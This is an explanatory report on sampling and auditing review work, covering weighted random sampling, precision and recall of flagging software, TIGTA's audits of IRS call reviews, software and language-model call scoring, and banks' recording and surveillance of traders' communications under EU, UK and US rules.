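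This works on average, but it may work badly in any single month. About 91% of the time, the 20 calls from experienced staff contain no fault and the estimate comes out near 60. The rest of the time there is usually one, which alone adds 450. Taking 50 calls from each group would lower the yield to 3.2 faults, but a fault found by chance among experienced staff would then add 180 instead of 450. *Don't Match the Noise* (2026), a paper on statistical audits, warns that very small selection probabilities produce very large weights. When the total weight varies from sample to sample, it describes a common remedy of dividing by the total of the weights actually drawn, which makes estimates steadier but slightly biased.

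Weighting cannot correct for a group that had no chance of selection, because the sample contains nothing from it. It also cannot correct for calls that a supervisor picked on a hunch, because nobody knows what chance the other calls had. A centre can therefore sample riskier groups as heavily as it likes, as long as it draws at random from every group.

Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) tested the idea on US tax returns in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*. The IRS audits about 15,000 random returns a year to measure how much tax goes unpaid, and separately audits returns that look suspicious. The researchers treated the random audits from 2006 to 2014 as if they were all the returns in the country and simulated different ways to choose 600 a year.

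Auditing tax returns chosen at random brought in $12.7 million over the simulated years. Always auditing the returns that a statistical model rated most likely to show underpayment brought in $43.6 million, but the model's estimate of the average underpayment was off by 16.4%. A third method chose returns at random, giving riskier ones a higher chance of selection, and then weighted the results. It brought in $41.5 million, and its estimate was off by only 0.4% on average, though that estimate varied about twice as much from run to run as the one from purely random audits.

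Never reviewing low-risk sessions can also make the selection of later sessions worse. Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, describe insurers who investigate the claims with the highest predicted chance of fraud and then use the results to update the prediction. The insurers never investigate the lowest-ranked claims, so a new kind of fraud among them would never enter the data. In the paper's simulations, this method could settle on a wrong model, while choosing claims at random, with probability proportional to predicted risk, appeared to find the right one. The paper proves only part of this result, and the rest depends on the simulations.

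### What flags find and what they miss

Flagging software takes risk-based sampling to its limit by sorting every session into one of two groups. Keep the 10,000 sessions and the 100 faulty ones, and let the program have a recall of 80%, with false alarms on 5% of the clean sessions. It flags 80 of the faulty sessions and 495 of the 9,900 clean ones, 575 in all. Its precision is 80 ÷ 575, or 14%. In general, with f for the share of clean sessions that set off a false alarm:

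precision = (p × recall) ÷ (p × recall + (1 − p) × f)

The program correctly passes 95% of clean sessions, but clean sessions are so numerous that six in seven flags are false. If faults were ten times rarer and the program performed just as well, the share of flags that are correct would fall to 1.6%.

Staff must then open the flagged sessions. If they have time for only 11% of them and pick at random, they open about 63 and find about 9 of the 100 faults, although the program flagged 80. Without the program, 63 sessions picked at random would contain fewer than one fault on average, so the program makes each hour of review about 14 times as productive.

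Recall, the harder of the two to measure, also depends on the 20 faulty sessions that sit among 9,425 unflagged ones. Levine calls the share of unflagged items that are faulty "elusion", and combines it with precision:

recall = (precision × flagged) ÷ (precision × flagged + elusion × unflagged)

Elusion in the example is 0.2%, but a low figure can mislead. If the program flagged nothing, elusion in the same centre would be 1%, which also sounds small. Levine warns that if 1% of all items are faulty and 1% of the unflagged items are faulty too, the program has done no better than guessing.

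Organisations that review no unflagged sessions, or review only a few and don't weight them, overestimate their recall. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give a hypothetical example from cancer screening in which 500 patients have a scan. The scan looks abnormal in 100 of them, of whom 75 have a biopsy and 50 have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy and five have cancer. Among the patients who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, a recall of 91%. But each biopsy after a normal scan represents ten patients, so the scan probably missed about 50 cancers. Scaling up the abnormal group in the same way gives about 67 cancers caught, so the corrected recall is 57%.

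The corrected figure is sensitive to small changes in the biopsy results. If two of the 40 biopsies, instead of five, had found cancer, recall would have been 77%. With one it would have been 87%, and with none 100%. Cronin and Vickers conclude that the standard corrections are inadequate when few missed cases turn up, which is normal for any flagging program that works reasonably well.

Only reviewing more unflagged sessions can solve this problem. The table uses the earlier example of the centre with 575 flags and assumes that staff already know 80 of them are real. It shows what staff could conclude, with 95% confidence, if every unflagged session they opened were clean.

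| Unflagged sessions reviewed, all clean | Missed faults still possible | Lowest possible recall | Chance of a clean sample when the program misses 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 280 | 22% | 81% |
| 300 | About 90 | 46% | 52% |
| 1,000 | About 27 | 75% | 11% |

The centre should expect a hundred reviews to come back clean four times in five, and that result cannot distinguish a good program from a poor one. The centre can save some of the work by sorting the unflagged sessions into bands by the program's score and drawing a random sample from each band. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) proposes this for social-media platforms that must report how much forbidden content they miss. Reviewers can then spend most of their time on the bands where faults are neither very rare nor nearly universal. If the scores are poor, the centre wastes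 some effort, but the estimate of missed faults stays unbiased because people make the final judgement and the sessions they review are drawn at random.

### Dividing the review hours

Suppose the centre has 100 review hours a month, enough for 300 reviews of 20 minutes each. A flagged session has a 14% chance of being faulty and an unflagged one a 0.2% chance. If the only aim were to find faults this month, reviewers should spend every hour on flagged sessions until none were left. The next table shows other ways to split the hours between flagged and random sessions, assuming reviewers notice 80% of faults. The last column shows how long it would take to rule out a 1% fault rate among unflagged sessions if the random reviews found no faults. A 1% rate would mean that the program's recall had dropped from 80% to about 46%.

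| Flags opened | Random unflagged sessions opened | Faults found a month | Time to rule out a 1% fault rate among unflagged sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 33 | Never |
| 270 | 30 | 30 | About 12 months |
| 200 | 100 | 22 | About 4 months |
| 0 | 300 | 0.5 | Just over a month |

A workable rule is to set the number of random reviews first and use the remaining reviews for flagged work. The centre decides what rate of unflagged faults it could not tolerate and how long it could go without knowing about it. The number of random reviews it needs in that time is three divided by that rate, then divided by the share of faults that reviewers notice. For a 1% rate and 80% noticed, that is 375 reviews, or about 30 a month if a year's delay is acceptable and 125 a month if the limit is three months. The calculation holds only while the work and the software stay much the same, so the count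 has to start again with a new version of either.

If nobody can name a tolerable rate, reviewing a random tenth of the hours is a reasonable place to start. In the tax simulation by Henderson and colleagues, choosing 10% of the audits at random cut the error in the estimate from 16.4% to 6.1%. It also lowered revenue from $43.6 million to $41.3 million, a drop small enough to be due to chance. Their estimate came from a model trained on all the audits. The 10% sample alone would have given an unbiased but much noisier estimate.

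Staff who cannot open every flag can sensibly start with the most alarming ones, but they should also open a few of the others at random. Otherwise they will measure precision only at the top of the list and apply that figure to all the flags.

Random reviews will always look inefficient next to reviews of flagged sessions, since in this example a reviewer would open about 470 unflagged sessions for each faulty one. A manager judged by the number of faults found has every reason to cut random reviews, and then has no way to learn that the program has started to miss things. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), in which the US Treasury's financial-crime unit fined U.S. Bank, describes a similar case. The bank used software to search for suspicious transactions and capped the number of alerts so that a small staff could keep up. It tested the caps by having investigators review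 samples of transactions just below the cut-off. In November 2011 they concluded that, over the past year, half of the transactions in those samples had led to a report to the authorities. Missed cases are most common near the cut-off, so the rate among all unflagged transactions must have been far lower, but the result was still clear evidence that the caps were too tight. The bank kept the caps and stopped the testing in April 2012.

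## What contact-centre reviews find

Companies seldom publish what their call reviews find, but the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), a government watchdog, listens to samples of IRS call recordings and publishes the results. Some of its audits assess the call handlers and others assess the IRS's own reviewers, so the audits provide figures for both faults in calls and mistakes in reviews.

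### The IRS's recordings and reviews

According to the IRS's February 2026 manual for managers, its Contact Recording system still records every call in full, as in the 2009 edition, but now captures the screen only in "a certain sample of cases". A privacy assessment by the IRS (2025) describes this as "a significant sampling of screens". Neither document gives a percentage. The IRS now normally erases recordings within 60 days instead of 45, though managers can keep individual ones for longer. The manual still reserves the recordings for monitoring performance, but the privacy assessment also lists union cases and criminal investigations among their uses.

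Central reviewers score at least four pieces of work a month for each trained call handler, up from the two that managers had to score in 2009. The four can include letters, so someone who handles both calls and letters may have only two calls scored. If a person's scores fall, the manager can request up to eight extra reviews a month for up to 60 days, or up to 12 if overall performance is no longer satisfactory. Call handlers who dispute a fault can ask their manager to take it back to the reviewers, and a more senior manager can appeal a second time.

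The IRS still draws its separate sample of calls to measure quality, and managers may share the results with the person who took the call. TIGTA's *Telephone Performance Measures Do Not Provide an Accurate Assessment of Service* (2019) reports that, in the year to September 2018, reviewers scored the accuracy of 23,793 of the 25.3 million calls that staff answered, or fewer than one in 1,000.

The IRS's *Embedded Quality (EQ) Program for Accounts Management*, the manual for these reviews, defines five measures: customer accuracy, regulatory accuracy, procedural accuracy, professionalism and timeliness. Customer accuracy is whether the caller got the right answer and the right outcome. Regulatory and procedural accuracy cover compliance with the law and with internal procedures. Each score is the share of applicable checklist items that the reviewer marked as correct. A call handler who is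 rude once may fail one professionalism item and pass the others, so the score falls by less than it would if the whole call were counted as rude.

### What the auditors heard

In TIGTA's *Taxpayers Continue to Experience Customer Service Issues* (2026), auditors listened to a random sample of 200 calls from the nearly 3.8 million that the IRS recorded on five telephone lines between mid-February and mid-May 2025. They judged that call handlers failed to give quality service in 52 of the 200 calls (26%). Nine of the 52 had more than one fault, so the numbers in the table add up to 63. The auditors worked from audio, so the last column is an inference about what a screen recording could have added.

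| Fault | Instances in 200 calls | What a listener can hear | What the screen could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call dropped, cut off or never transferred | 22 | That the call ended too early | Whether the call handler ended it or a program failed |
| Long or repeated holds | 20 | How long the caller waited | Whether the call handler was researching, waiting for a slow page or doing something else |
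| Wrong information | 14 | Mistakes about general rules, questions the call handler should have asked | Whether amounts and dates matched the caller's account |
| Discourtesy, jargon or background noise | 7 | Nearly all of it | Very little |

Reviewers could hear most of these faults in the audio but often couldn't tell what caused them. Of the 22 calls in the first row, eight dropped before the caller's problem was solved, the call handler disconnected five, and nine ended after the call handler promised a transfer that never happened. IRS managers suggested system faults, human error and deliberate hang-ups as possible causes. IRS call handlers use a desktop program with their telephones, so a screen recording might show whether somebody clicked to end the call.

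Screen recordings matter most when the answer depends on the caller's own account. TIGTA read the IRS's quality reports from October 2020 to July 2025 and found that incomplete account research was one of the most common recurring errors. A call handler who skips a page of the account may sound as confident as one who read it. A reviewer with only the audio has to look up the account afterwards, when it may have changed.

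The 26% is the rate in the sample. Across all calls, the auditors estimated that service fell short in 28%, or about 1.05 million calls. The two rates differ because the auditors took 100 calls from each of two departments, although Accounts Management had 1.7 times as many calls as Compliance Services. They estimated that service fell short in 18% of calls to Compliance Services, which deals with debts and under-reported income, and in 34% of calls to Accounts Management, which deals with refunds, account changes and identity theft. At 95% confidence, the rate could be anywhere from 8% to 37% for Compliance Services and from 21% to 48% for Accounts Management. TIGTA describes the 1.05 million as taxpayers, but it counted calls, and people whose calls drop probably ring again.

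The audit also leaves out people who never reached a call handler. In the year to September 2025, IRS staff answered more than 28 million of more than 68 million attempted calls. Some of the other callers heard an automated message and some gave up.

An earlier TIGTA audit, *Limited Testing Shows Taxpayers Generally Received Courteous and Professional IRS Telephone Service* (2025), judged only how professional IRS call handlers were. TIGTA had received nearly 250 complaints about them in the first five months of 2024, and its evaluators listened to 831 calls from April and May of that year. They found 90 instances of unprofessional behaviour, or 11%. In 51 of them the call handler was discourteous, for example by interrupting the caller or rushing to end the call. Another 24 involved long holds and 15 involved background noise from the call handler's end. The evaluators heard loud noise in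 47 other calls, but traced it to the caller in 18 and could not trace it in 29.

The evaluators separately counted 128 dropped or disconnected calls (15%), and could not tell whether the call handler, the caller or the telephone system had ended them. If no call fell into both groups, the evaluators found something wrong in 218 of the 831 calls, or 26%. This matches the 2026 figure by coincidence, since the 2026 auditors also checked whether answers were correct and counted holds that lasted little more than seven minutes, whereas the waits reported in 2025 ran from 15 to 80 minutes.

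The 2025 sample also covered the telephone lines at different rates. The busiest line received 1.57 million calls and supplied 328 recordings, while a line for changing appointments received about 81,000 calls and supplied 90. TIGTA did not weight the results to correct for this, so the 11% applies to the 831 sampled calls, not to all 2.3 million that the lines received.

The IRS's own figures look much better than either audit. For the year to September 2018, it reported that callers got the right answer in 96.1% of calls about their accounts and 95.4% of calls about tax law. Most of the gap comes from different definitions. A long hold or a rude tone does not count against customer accuracy if the caller eventually gets the right answer. The 2026 auditors heard wrong information in 14 of 200 calls, or 7%, which is close to the IRS's error rate of about 4% to 5%, given the small sample and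 the different years and lines.

TIGTA's auditors and the IRS's reviewers also largely agreed about what goes wrong. For years, the IRS's reports had noted botched transfers, poor courtesy and call handlers who did not explain next steps. Managers responded with training videos, workshops and written aids. The IRS's rules did not require anyone to check that a call handler had completed the training or that it had worked. IRS managers blamed some of the repeated problems on high staff turnover. TIGTA recommended that staff record the circumstances of every dropped call. The IRS agreed, but said it would send an alert reminding staff of the procedures.

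### How often the reviewers are wrong

TIGTA has also tested the IRS's reviewers, and the results depend heavily on what evidence the auditors had. TIGTA's *Improved Internal Controls and Contact Recording Are Needed* (2005) covered walk-in tax offices, which did not yet record conversations. Managers stood near their staff, watched them help a taxpayer and filled in a form. The auditors examined 310 of these forms, but 82 held too little information to show whether the taxpayer had received the right answer. Of the other 228, 38 contained errors that affected the accuracy rating, or 21% when weighted to represent all the forms. Nearly all of the 310 had errors in the ratings for the other four measures. The IRS stopped using the data as a quality measure for two years.

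The next audit, of telephone reviews, was much more favourable. At the time, reviewers listened to calls live and wrote down the main points. TIGTA's *Data Used to Report Toll-Free Telephone Quality Are Reliable* (2006) compared 114 scores with these notes and found problems with nine, only two of which concerned accuracy. This test could show whether a score followed from the reviewer's notes, but not whether the notes were right, because a reviewer who misheard the call would have made the same mistake in the notes and the score.

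The 2019 audit was a more direct test, because the auditors reviewed calls that IRS reviewers had already scored. The reviewers had misjudged the accuracy of eight of 111 tax-law calls (7.2%) and five of 116 account calls (4.3%). The IRS reported error rates of 4.6% and 3.9% for that year, so reviewers' mistakes were at least as common as the errors they were looking for.

Some of those eight mistakes were probably bad answers that reviewers had passed. If the 111 tax-law calls were typical, reviewers had marked about five of them as wrong. Even if all five marks were unfair, at least three of the mistakes would be bad answers that reviewers had missed. If all eight were, the true error rate would be about 12% instead of 4.6%. Because the sample is small, the true share of misjudged tax-law calls could be anywhere from about 3% to 14%. IRS managers agreed to make sure that reviewers scored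 calls properly, but TIGTA thought their plan to follow existing procedures would not solve the problem.

An audit like this is possible only if the recordings still exist. In 2006 the IRS was about to replace reviewers' notes with recordings that it would generally erase within six months, and TIGTA warned that nobody would then be able to audit the accuracy figures. The IRS now normally keeps recordings for no more than 60 days. The 2026 audit used calls from February 2025 but began in June, so the IRS had presumably kept those recordings longer than usual.

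### Scoring every call with software

Software can score all the calls that reviewers have no time for. Speech recognition first turns the audio into text and marks who is speaking. Older speech-analytics programs then search the text for set words or phrases, such as a required privacy notice or a threat to complain. Newer ones use a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text that can answer questions in ordinary language. The centre gives the model the transcript and a question from the scorecard, such as "Did the call handler explain why the caller had to wait?", and the model answers yes, no or not applicable. The software adds up the answers and flags low-scoring calls for a person to review.

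Mistakes carry over from one step to the next. If speech recognition transcribes "can't" as "can", a correct answer about a tax deduction becomes a wrong one in the transcript, and the model may mark it as a fault. A phrase search can confirm that a call handler read out a notice, but not whether the caller understood it. A language model handles different wordings better, but it may accept a plausible wrong answer unless the centre gives it the correct rules.

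The IRS has the first of these steps. According to its 2025 privacy assessment, the recording system sends audio to a component called Contact Analytics for transcription. The same assessment answers "No" to a question about whether the system uses artificial intelligence, presumably because of how the form defines the term, since speech recognition generally relies on machine learning. Under the 2026 manual, people still score call handlers each month.

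A contact centre can find some faults without a transcript. Telephone systems commonly log how long each hold lasts, so a simple rule could list every call with more than seven minutes on hold, and would probably catch most of the 20 long holds that TIGTA's auditors found by listening. A transcript could reveal jargon or a missing question, but rudeness is partly a matter of tone, which text doesn't capture. Neither a program that reads only the transcript nor a human reviewer who has only the audio can tell whether the call handler quoted the right balance, because neither has access to the caller's account.

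Using software to score all 700 of a call handler's monthly calls removes the sampling error that comes with reviewing only a handful, but not the software's own errors. If the software misinterprets a certain accent, it will do so on every call, and the average score will be precise but wrong.

Sellers and buyers often judge call-scoring software by how often it agrees with human reviewers, but this figure is misleading when faults are rare, just as it is when comparing two human reviewers. IRS reviewers passed 95.4% of tax-law calls in 2018, so a program that passed every call without analysing it would agree with them 95.4% of the time. The reviewers misjudged about 7.2% of these calls, so a program that made no mistakes would agree with them less often, about 92.8% of the time.

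A better test measures precision and recall on the faulty calls, against a standard more reliable than one reviewer's opinion. Two reviewers could score a random set of calls separately, without seeing the program's answers, and then resolve any disagreements. The set has to include calls that the program passed. The centre should report results for each scorecard item, because a program cannot reliably match human reviewers on items such as listening, on which reviewers disagree with each other. The test should use the centre's own calls, since a seller's figure from another company's calls may not carry over. The centre should repeat the test whenever the speech recognition or the model changes.

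Scoring every call also creates more follow-up work than the people involved can do. Suppose the IRS used a program to score 28 million calls a year for wrong information, and it wrongly failed 5% of the accurate ones. If 7% of calls contained wrong information, as in the 2026 sample, the program would raise about 1.3 million false flags a year, more than 50 times the number of calls that the IRS's quality reviewers scored for accuracy in 2018. A call handler who takes 700 calls a month would receive about 33 false flags a month, and could dispute each of them under the IRS's present rules.

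A centre can still use the program to estimate its overall fault rate, provided that people also score a random sample of the same calls:

corrected rate = program's rate on all calls + (reviewers' rate − program's rate on the sampled calls)

If the program marks 9% of all calls as failures, and on the sampled calls it marks 10% while reviewers mark 6%, the corrected rate is 9% minus the 4-point difference, or 5%. This simple correction gives a better estimate than the human sample alone only when the program and the reviewers disagree on fewer calls than the reviewers fail. That is easy to achieve for a common fault such as a long hold, but it would not be for the IRS's tax-law answers, because reviewers fail fewer than 5% of those calls and their own mistakes would produce disagreement on about 7%.

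## Mandatory recording and monitoring of traders' communications

Laws in Europe and the United States require banks and brokers to record certain conversations of their traders and keep the recordings for a specified period, whereas a contact centre can usually decide how many calls to record. The laws largely leave banks and brokers to decide how many recordings to review.

Banks recorded calls before any law required it. AFME's *Recording Requirements for Mobile Devices, Electronic Communications, and Videoconferencing* (2021), a paper by a trade association of European banks, says that banks often used early recordings to settle what the two sides had agreed, such as whether a client had said "buy" or "sell". Banks typically kept the recordings for about three months, because storage was expensive and disputes about a trade came to light quickly. Regulators later began to ask for the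 recordings in their own investigations, and formal rules followed.

### What European law requires

MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment firms, made recording compulsory from January 2018. Its predecessor let each member state decide whether to require it (Hogan Lovells, *Recordkeeping and telephone and email recording*, 2016). The committee of European securities regulators that recommended the change wanted evidence for disputes between firms and clients, help supervising how firms treat clients, and a way to deter and detect market abuse, the legal term for insider dealing and price manipulation.

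Article 16(7) of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2014/65/EU* (2014) requires firms to record telephone conversations and electronic communications about trades they make on their own account and about client orders they receive, pass on or carry out. This includes conversations meant to lead to such a trade, even if no trade follows. ESMA takes this to include talk of prices, bids, offers and requests for quotes, whether with a client or another broker.

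According to ESMA (2016), electronic communications include video conferences, faxes, emails, text messages, chat and mobile apps. ESMA left the list open because new technology would soon make it outdated. ESMA (2017) says the directive does not cover investment advice in itself, but a firm has to record advice when the client is about to place an order. Firms still find the boundary unclear. In January 2025 ESMA received a question, published as *Scope of the record keeping obligation of telephone conversations and electronic communications* (2025), about calls that only describe investments and cannot end in a trade.

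A firm must take "all reasonable steps" to record these conversations on any equipment it provides or allows, and to stop staff from having them on private equipment that it cannot record. Face-to-face meetings need only a written note, which must include the time, place, people present and details of any order. The firm keeps all these records for five years, or up to seven if the regulator asks, and clients can request copies of their own.

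Article 76 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/565* (2016) also requires firms to store recordings in a form that people can replay but cannot alter or delete. Firms must keep an up-to-date register of the people who have approved devices, and review their procedures whenever they allow a new means of communication.

The UK carried these duties into its own rulebook, in a chapter called SYSC 10A, and AFME says that Brexit did not change the UK's approach. UK regulators had also extended the duty to some fund-management work that the EU rules leave out. Banks generally think the duty does not cover corporate finance advice, such as helping a company plan a share sale. Some record it anyway, because recording every line is easier than working out which employees need a recorded one.

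### The American rules

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates US futures and swaps markets. A future is a contract to buy or sell something later at a price agreed now. In a swap, two parties exchange payments, for example a fixed interest rate for a variable one. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 brought swap dealers under the CFTC. The Act requires them to keep daily trading records along with "electronic mail, instant messages, and recordings of telephone calls", as quoted by the CFTC.

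CFTC rule 23.202 requires a dealer to keep all the records needed to reconstruct each swap. The dealer must be able to search them by transaction and by counterparty, the firm on the other side of the trade (eCFR, *Daily trading records*).

Rule 1.35 covers futures brokers, retail currency dealers and members of exchanges. In 2012 the CFTC extended it to telephone calls about quotes, orders and prices "that lead to the execution of a transaction". The firms must also keep written messages, including text messages (Federal Register, 2015). The CFTC (2015) later excused some market participants from parts of the rule.

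Rule 1.31 sets the retention periods. eCFR's *Regulatory records; retention and production* gives the text as it stood in June 2026.

| | EU and UK | CFTC rules |
|---|---|---|
| Calls covered | Calls about the firm's own trades and clients' orders, including calls that lead to no trade | Under rule 1.35, calls that lead to a trade |
| Retention of calls | Five years, or up to seven if the regulator asks | At least one year |
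| Retention of written messages | The same as for calls | At least five years, and for some swap records five years after the swap ends |
| Duty to review the recordings | Periodic, "risk based and proportionate" | None in rule 1.31 |
| Minimum share to review | None | None |

The American rule on calls is narrower, but brokers still have to record calls it doesn't cover, because nobody knows in advance which ones will lead to a trade. The difference only affects which recordings they may delete afterwards. Retention periods matter more, because an American investigator who starts work two years after a suspicious trade can read the traders' messages but may find that the firm has lawfully erased their calls. ESMA cites complicated investigations as a reason for regulators to ask European firms to keep records for more than five years.

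### Voice, text and the occasional screen

Nearly all of these records are sound or text. Lawmakers covered traders' on-screen activity by requiring data about each order. A European firm must immediately record every client order and every decision to deal, and keep enough information for a regulator to retrace each key stage of a transaction. A regulator can therefore see that a trader bought 5 million euros at 10:02, but not which prices or news the trader had on screen at 10:01.

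Video calls count as electronic communications, but in November 2020 some of AFME's members were still unsure whether recording only the sound would be enough. A spreadsheet shared during a call becomes part of the record only if the bank records the picture; otherwise a reviewer can hear people discuss it but can't see it. Recording the picture takes more storage, though, and the software that searches the recordings works mostly on text.

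### How much a firm must review

Article 76(6) requires firms to "periodically monitor" their records of orders and transactions, including the conversations about them, in a way that is "risk based and proportionate". ESMA says firms should do this "regularly and when necessary on an ad-hoc basis". A firm should also use the results of earlier monitoring and audits to decide how often and how widely to check. For instance, if an audit finds that one desk keeps using an unrecorded line, that desk should get more checks the following year.

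Neither text sets a percentage, a minimum number of calls or a fixed interval. A bank that listens to one call in 10,000 could comply if it can explain to the regulator why that is enough for its business, while a bank that listens to one in 100 could fall short if it ignores its riskiest desk. A fixed percentage would be easier to enforce, but firms could meet it by reviewing only short, harmless messages.

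ESMA's four minimum aims for monitoring are to show whether staff follow the recording procedures, whether those procedures are adequate, whether the firm can easily access the records, and whether the records accurately reconstruct a transaction. All four concern the quality of the archive, so a firm could achieve them without detecting any misconduct by traders. However, ESMA also expects monitoring to help catch market abuse and wants firms to consider how likely misconduct is.

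In the United States, CFTC rule 1.31 requires firms to keep records authentic, reliable and open to inspection, but does not mention reviewing them. Firms may still need to review records under their general duty to supervise staff. When the CFTC extended the recording rule in 2012, it said the change would help it "preserve critical evidence in enforcement investigations", which does not require routine review.

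### From a conversation to an alert

Traders at large banks produce too many calls and messages for the banks to meet even a loose monitoring duty by checking records at random, so software searches the records and raises alerts for people to review. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK regulator that succeeded the FSA, surveyed eleven wholesale banks. Its *Multi-firm review into off-channel communications* (2025) describes how parts of this process work and where they fail.

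Firms first collect the records from desk phones, mobile phones, email and chat systems, often through outside suppliers. Some banks told the FCA about service outages, late data and missing recordings. They also found it hard to verify that they had captured everything they should have. A missing recording raises no alert, so one way to check is to compare the telephone company's list of calls with the list of recordings.

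Software then turns the calls into text. The FCA reports that one bank's transcription service was largely inaccurate. Even moderate errors matter when the transcripts are searched for set phrases. If the service gets 90% of words right and its errors are independent, it transcribes a three-word phrase correctly 73% of the time (0.9³), so the search misses more than a quarter of the calls that contain the phrase once. At 80% accuracy it misses about half. Real errors probably cluster on noisy lines, and trading jargon may be especially hard to transcribe.

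The search usually begins with a word list, which the banks call a lexicon. It may contain phrases such as "keep this between us" and the names of messaging apps. Banks in the FCA's survey had added emojis, animated images and terms that suggest "channel hopping", a move from a recorded channel to an unrecorded one. Word lists are easy to explain to a regulator, but they flag innocent uses of listed phrases and miss traders who use a private code, so some banks also use language-processing models.

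Suppose a trader writes to a client, "call me on my mobile in five". The software raises an alert, and a compliance analyst reads the surrounding messages and may check what the two traded that day. If they had been arranging lunch, the analyst closes the alert and notes the reason. If the client had just asked about a large order that was not yet public, the analyst passes the case to a more senior investigator, who can search more records and interview the trader. In the EU and the UK, the bank must report a reasonable suspicion of market abuse to the regulator.

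The first analyst's decision deserves as much checking as the software, because closing an alert usually ends the matter. Some of the smaller banks in the FCA's survey set deadlines for reviewing alerts and rated their performance red, amber or green. This shows managers whether a backlog is growing, but it also rewards analysts for closing alerts quickly. Having a reviewer check a random sample of closed alerts, without knowing the first decision, would show whether analysts close too many.

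Banks have also begun to explore using AI to filter out false alerts before an analyst sees them. This saves work, but the bank then has to sample the discarded alerts, like any other unflagged records, to learn what the filter misses.

### Few published figures on alerts

Regulators do not seem to publish how many alerts banks raise on traders' communications, or how many alerts analysts escalate or close as false. In the FCA's survey, the large banks with the best internal reporting tracked how analysts resolved alerts, and the smaller banks with the best reporting tracked the number of alerts and investigations over time. The FCA did not publish these figures.

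Ritz Herald's *Best Communications Archiving Platforms for Finance (2026)*, a promotional article that ranks software products, gives the only figures available. It says that Shield, a surveillance vendor, has an alert rate of 0.15% and reduces false alerts by 97%. If the rate is per message or call, a bank that handles a million a day would get 1,500 alerts daily. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take about 16 analysts working eight-hour days. Most of the alerts would probably be false, since misconduct is rare.

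The 97% cut in false alerts is less informative because the article does not say what the software was compared with or how many real cases it missed. A vendor could get the same cut by raising the threshold until the software flagged almost nothing.

Banks' checks on money laundering are better documented, although they search payments rather than conversations. In October 2026 US authorities imposed penalties totalling $1.2 billion on Bank of America. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *AML Regulatory Roundup* (2026), the national bank regulator found that the bank had failed to report between 18% and 44% of potentially suspicious activity. This was partly because the bank had too few investigators for its open cases, and partly because its software sometimes failed to open a case when the activity was suspicious enough to need one. More staff would have helped with the backlog but not with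 cases that the software never opened. U.S. Bank had deliberately left suspicious activity undetected in a similar way, by capping its alerts to match the size of its staff.

These percentages should not be applied to communications surveillance, because payments come in a standard format, while people can disguise what they mean in conversation. Software that searches conversations may well miss more.

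### Conversations on private phones

This surveillance cannot cover conversations the bank never recorded. Regulators call these off-channel communications. They range from a trader giving a client inside information on WhatsApp to a colleague texting that a meeting has moved.

AFME describes a serious British case. In March 2017 the FCA fined an investment banker £37,198 for sharing confidential information over WhatsApp with two friends, one of whom was also a client of his bank. The information included clients' identities and the fee the bank would charge for its work on a deal. The bank's word lists could not have flagged the messages, because they were not in its archive.

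The FCA's 2025 review describes how banks try to keep staff on recorded channels. Many give client-facing staff a work phone, and some choose brightly coloured ones so that a private phone stands out on the trading floor. Some ban personal numbers in out-of-office replies, because clients will use whatever number they see. Two banks compare how much employees use the approved apps and look into anyone who uses them far less than colleagues in similar jobs. This check uses the absence of messages as evidence, which a search of recorded messages cannot do, though low use may also mean that someone prefers the telephone.

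The eleven banks reported 178 breaches of their own policies in the previous twelve months. Three banks accounted for 131 of them, five for the other 47, and three reported none. People at director grade or above, who set the example for other staff, were involved in 41% of the breaches. That is a large share, though the FCA does not say what proportion of staff hold that grade.

The FCA warns against ranking banks by these totals, because the differences may reflect how well each bank looks for breaches. The FCA relied on the banks' own data and did not examine anyone's phone. A breach of a bank's policy may also be lawful, since many banks ban business messages that the rules allow. Banks said they could punish serious breaches by limiting bonuses, delaying promotion or dismissing people, but the FCA found no evidence that any had used the most severe penalties.

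### The American penalties

US regulators did pursue messages on employees' personal phones. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, brought its first large case against JPMorgan's securities arm in December 2021. The case arose from other investigations in which the firm had not searched employees' personal phones for relevant messages. The SEC then opened inquiries at other banks, which collected messages from the personal phones of a sample of their staff, including senior bankers. The banks' own alerts therefore contributed little to these cases.

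Estimates of the total penalties differ. *Off-channel communications in financial services*, a briefing by the law firm Macfarlanes, says that more than 100 firms have paid the SEC over $2 billion, an average of roughly $20 million each. *SIFMA Calls on SEC to Amend Communications and Record Retention Rules* reports that SIFMA, the trade association for US securities firms, puts the total at more than $2.2 billion. *What to Expect in SEC Rulemaking*, by the law firm Sidley, gives over $1.1 billion for cases that the SEC and the industry's self-regulator, FINRA, brought from 2022. Sidley may be counting fewer rounds of settlements. The CFTC brought its own cases, and its fines would come on top of the SEC's.

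The SEC penalised firms for failing to keep messages, regardless of their content. Its commissioners noted that the cases focused mainly on records rather than underlying misconduct, according to AltsWire's *SIFMA Urges SEC to Modernize Off-Channel Communications Rules*. SIFMA objects that this amounts to strict liability, under which a firm is at fault even if it made a serious effort to comply. ICI, the investment funds' trade body, calls the penalties on asset managers "vastly disproportionate" in *SEC Should Adapt Off-Channel Communications Rules for 21st Century* (2026).

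There is a case for strict enforcement, because if the SEC could act only when a missing message contained misconduct, firms would have the least to fear when the evidence was permanently lost, and employees with something to hide would have the most reason to use private phones. The industry's best reply is that the requirement is too broad, since a firm can hardly prevent every text about business and most such texts are probably harmless. The penalties are also poor evidence of how much misconduct took place on private phones, because the cases did not set out to measure it.

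### Changes in 2025 and 2026

British and American regulators have not tightened the rules. The FCA said in August 2025 that it did not intend to write new rules for every possible messaging channel. Macfarlanes notes that the FCA has preferred supervision to large-scale enforcement. The FCA plans to keep discussing breach data with the banks.

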